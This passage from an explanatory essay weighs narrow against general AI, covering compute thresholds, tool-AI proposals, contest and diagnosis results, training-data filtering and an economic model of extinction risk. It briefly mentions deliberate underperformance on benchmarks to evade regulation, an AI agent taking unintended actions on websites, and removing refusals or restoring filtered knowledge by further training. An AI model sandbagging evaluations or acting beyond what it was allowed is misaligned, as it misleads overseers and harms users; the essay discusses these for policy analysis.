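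Raising the threshold would limit the growing number of covered models but miss more of the small models that are capable, and lowering it would do the reverse. The Commission may use benchmarks in future, which would measure abilities directly, but developers that wanted to avoid the duties would then have a reason to make their models do badly on them. Hiding tens of millions of chip-hours is much harder than getting a poor score on purpose. Regulators could therefore keep using compute to decide which large models to examine early, and test for specific dangerous abilities to find the small and narrow models that the compute threshold misses.

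## Could narrow systems give most of the benefits with less of the risk?

Lawmakers who sort AI systems by breadth assume that companies will keep building broad ones, but some people in the field would rather they didn't. Curing diseases and finding cleaner energy may not require a broad system, so perhaps society could get most of what it wants from AI without the most dangerous systems. Aguirre, the Microsoft executive Mustafa Suleyman and the engineer Eric Drexler have each proposed a way to do this, and their proposals limit different things.

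Aguirre calls the alternative "tool AI". In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre would forbid only systems that are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence together. Systems strong in two of these would need careful management. Tool AI therefore doesn't have to be narrow. A highly intelligent general system that only answers questions would qualify. So would a combination of limited systems that was broad and skilled as a whole, even if no single part came close to AGI.

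A tool that acts on its own would need a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Waymo can offer something like this for the streets it has mapped, but nobody can offer it for a general assistant. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs written by AI will help. AI has become extremely good at proofs since he wrote this, but a proof needs an exact statement to prove, and nobody has an exact definition of harmless advice as engineers do of a working off switch.

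*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that far exceeds people within particular domains but has limited breadth and autonomy. Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects it to bring "almost all the benefits" while avoiding the most extreme risks. Two of his three examples, medicine and clean energy, fit the description. The third, a companion for everyone that helps with learning, work and emotional support, is very broad. Microsoft AI also advertises a general reasoning model on the website that carries its *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

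The oldest of the proposals is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler expects general ability to come from a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, instead of from one agent with its own goals. A translation service might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but it only translates the text it is given and then stops.

The main weakness of a collection of narrow tools is that somebody has to build a new one for every new task. Drexler's plan addresses this by having some AI services build others. But this makes the plan depend on automated AI research, the ability that could set off explosive growth. Drexler argues that basic research on algorithms can safely go fast as long as people guide the applications closely. He also accepts that AI services could help malicious users and make dangerous agents easier to build. *Unfortunately,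 I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later disclaimer that the importance of worries about agents is "assumed, not debated".

As Drexler pointed out, translation, speech recognition and image recognition mostly came from separate systems in 2019. A single model now does all three, so the forecast of many specialised systems has held up badly. The idea of giving a knowledgeable system a short, bounded job has held up much better, and a lot of ordinary chatbot use works this way.

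### Why companies build general models anyway

Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and is useful for 1,000 jobs, or $1 million per job. If each specialised system costs $5 million, the general model is cheaper for any company that wants to cover more than 200 jobs. A general model also learns shared skills such as reading only once, while the developer of separate systems has to pay for them each time.

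A specialised system can be cheaper to run because it is often smaller. If it saves one cent per use, it earns back its $5 million after 500 million uses. Translation easily reaches that number, but most tasks in an economy never will. With these invented but plausible figures, companies would build narrow systems for a few very common tasks and use a general model for the rest.

Customers also push for more autonomous AI. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI that acts will outcompete AI that only advises people.

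One is speed and cost. A person who has to approve a trading system's decisions slows it down, so the firm is tempted to remove the person. The person may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, the human partners' mistakes were increasingly deciding games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

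The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. Gwern also argues that, given enough experience, an agent should do at least as well as a tool because it can always decline to act.

That last argument shows what an agent could do, but real agents don't always hold back when they should. Claude, for example, has taken unintended actions on real websites. The economic argument is stronger. *Aren't AIs just tools?* also makes it, noting that laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them.

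Gwern writes about autonomy, though, and says little about breadth. Agents can be narrow, as trading programs and chess engines are. A rule that allowed only narrow AI would leave the pressure for autonomy unchanged, and narrow agents could satisfy much of the demand. Tool AI in Aguirre's sense is harder to sustain, because a company that keeps people in charge of every important decision may lose customers to one that doesn't. Gwern accepts that law or fear of disasters might slow or even stop the shift toward autonomy. Suleyman, writing from inside a company, describes the same difficulty as a collective action problem in which less safe systems might develop faster.

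### Specialists against generalists

Programming contests offer one of the few direct comparisons between general and specialised systems. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports results for o1, a general model; o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialised for contests; and o3, the next general model. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a gold medal required about 360 of 600 points.

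| System | Type | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024, with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | general | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi | specialised | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | general | 2724 | 396 |

OpenAI's engineers gave o1-ioi extra training on hard programming problems, split each contest problem into parts, generated 10,000 solutions per part and designed a procedure for choosing among them. OpenAI used a much simpler procedure for o3. During training, o3 had learned by itself to write a slow but reliable program and check its faster solution against it.

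This result doesn't quite prove that general models beat specialised ones, though it is often taken as proof. Specialisation clearly helped o1. The later model had far more training, some of it on newer data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of breadth from that of a better model. The result does show how briefly a specialised model can stay ahead.

By September 2026, a specialised system had outscored every human contestant at the 2026 Olympiad, with 535 points to the best human's 498. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) built the system by training NVIDIA's largest Nemotron model further on contest problems and letting it revise its answers after seeing how earlier attempts had scored.

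They also specialised a small model, which uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. With one attempt at each problem of the 2025 Olympiad, it earned 48.5% of the points, while an untuned general model that uses 55 billion parameters at a time earned 45.5%. The small model is also much cheaper to run. But a stronger general model, GLM 5.2, earned 66.0%, and the small model had learned from 1.2 million worked solutions written by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

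Both of NVIDIA's specialists began as general models, and the small one was also trained with a general model as its teacher. The method has no step that removes the abilities they started with. They are better described as general models with one very strong skill than as narrow AI.

AlphaFold, by contrast, learned from protein data and has no language model inside it. Neither does GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023. It learned from about four decades of weather records, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute, and beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. Systems like these are narrow in how they are built as well as in what they do, and they are the best evidence for Aguirre and Suleyman's view.

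They also had unusually good conditions. Decades of scientific work had produced a large, clean set of examples, and anyone could check an answer against a measured structure or the next day's weather. Many valuable problems in science share these conditions, but running a clinical trial or managing a hospital does not.

### A medical specialist with a general model inside

Suleyman's main example of a domain-specific superintelligence is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for diagnosing patients. Starting from a short description of a patient, it asks questions, orders tests and determines when it has enough information for a diagnosis. A study in Science in October 2026 found it more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports. Its accuracy was 83.2%, against 36.1% for physicians,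 on 304 hard cases from a medical journal, and 80.3% against 46.8% on 325 emergency cases, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

The product is narrow, but it runs on general models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single language model plays five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks the tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for errors. The design works with models from several companies, and the Science study tried a number of them.

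| Model | Hard cases, model alone | Hard cases, with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | nearly 69% |

With a short, plain prompt, GPT-5 alone was more than twice as accurate as the physicians. The general model therefore accounts for roughly 43 of the 47 points between the doctors and MAI-DxO. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that Microsoft's design also cut the estimated cost of a case by about $3,000, from $8,400. On emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without Microsoft's design, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*.

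(The physicians worked alone, with reference materials. In real life, specialists or whole teams would handle cases this hard, and the study didn't include them.)

Suleyman writes that a domain-specific system like MAI-DxO "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges". That is fair for the product, because a hospital can test it on one kind of task and a doctor can review each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The claim doesn't apply to GPT-5.5, which can still write software or explain laboratory methods to anyone who uses it outside the product. MAI-DxO also depends on general models, so it would become unavailable if a government banned them.

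Microsoft's next project may be a better test. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes work with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, on a leading model built specifically for healthcare. If that model matched GPT-5.5 at diagnosis and was poor at everything else, it would be strong evidence for Suleyman's view. But the model will probably need a lot of general knowledge, because patients describe their illnesses in ordinary language and mention their jobs, travels and pets.

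### Can developers make a general model narrower?

The easiest way to narrow a general-purpose model is to restrict the product, as Microsoft does. A company can also train the model to refuse certain subjects, but the model keeps the knowledge, and anyone who can download it can usually train the refusals away. A more thorough method is to remove a dangerous subject from the training data so the model never learns it.

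O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents containing knowledge relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the subject. The models substantially resisted relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

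In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, filtering was equivalent to cutting the computing used to learn medicine by a factor of 7,000. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the leading models are far larger.

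Filtering has worked less well in other studies. In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), it lowered a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's margin over guessing fell by about a third. The developers of Evo 2, a biological model, left data on human viruses out of its training. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) found that further training on the genomes of 110 such viruses restored some of the missing ability, although it was still weak.

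Filtering is also simple to get around. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it, so a filtered model with internet access is much less narrow than the same model without that access.

Filtering is also limited to dangers that consist of knowledge about an identifiable subject. It works fairly well for biological weapons, though it makes the model somewhat less useful to legitimate researchers. It works badly for hacking, which grows out of ordinary programming, because a model trained without any code would be of no use to programmers. Deception and persuasion are even harder to filter out, since nearly every novel contains some of each. Filtering can remove a few subjects from a general model, but it doesn't make the model narrow.

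### How much risk is the extra income worth?

Relying on narrow systems would probably slow growth. In RAND's comparison, the output lost by 2045 was worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. American government agencies value preventing one death at very roughly $10 million, which makes 340 million American lives worth over 110 times GDP. On that basis, giving up the output would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points.

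Jones (2024) treats the question more carefully in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year that everybody dies. Society decides how many years to run the AI before switching it off and keeping the level of income reached by then.

Another year of AI is worthwhile if a 10% rise in income is worth more than 1% of the value of being alive. Call a person's income c and the wellbeing it brings u(c), and let u′(c) be the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. Society should continue as long as

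u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) < 10% ÷ 1% = 10

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. It rises as people get richer, because another dollar matters less to them while life matters just as much, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number called gamma (γ). Jones uses the standard formula u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) ÷ (1−γ), where ū is a constant that sets the value of life. When γ is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the last term, and every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

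| γ | Years of AI | Income at the end (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.4% |

A society with γ at 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With γ at 2, it stops before incomes double. Economists use values throughout this range, so people who agree about what AI can do may still disagree about whether to build it.

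Even unlimited income has little effect on this. If γ is 2 and life today scores 6, no amount of money can raise the score above 7, so a single gamble on infinite wealth is worth taking only if the chance of extinction is below one in seven.

Jones points out that longer lives do change the answer, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. The right-hand column below gives a simplified calculation, which assumes that AI also cuts the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5% and that people value each future year 1% less than the year before.

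| γ | Highest acceptable risk for unlimited income | The same, if AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | anything short of certain extinction | anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 14% | 36% |
| 3 | 8% | 31% |

This makes medicine the most important part of the argument for narrow AI. If specialised medical systems could halve death rates on their own, AGI would add only money, and the highest acceptable risk would fall back to 14% or 8%. If only AGI could halve death rates, people with a γ of 2 or 3 would have reason to accept much larger risks. Today's evidence is mixed, since AlphaFold works without a general model but MAI-DxO needs one.

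Narrow systems might also produce cures more slowly, and Aguirre concedes that later cures are "a real cost". At a death rate of 1% a year, about one in ten people alive today would die during a ten-year delay. But Jones's simple model counts only people living now. Anyone who also cares about future generations will consider extinction far worse than the tables imply, and will be much less concerned about a ten-year delay.

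The model also fixes the yearly risk at 1%, so waiting for safety research has no benefit in the model. In reality, waiting could be valuable. Aguirre's case for tool AI depends heavily on this, because people can build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, but they can't undo a catastrophe. Narrow AI also carries some risk, particularly in biology, so these limits apply to the difference in risk between general and narrow AI, which nobody has reliably estimated.

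The simple model also leaves out who receives the extra income. If AGI made people 55 times richer on average but most of the money went to the owners of computing, workers whose wages had collapsed would have taken the risk for very little. The model also assumes that a single planner decides for everyone. A company that stops on its own immediately gives up its share of the gains, and it lowers the world's risk only to the extent that its rivals don't carry on.
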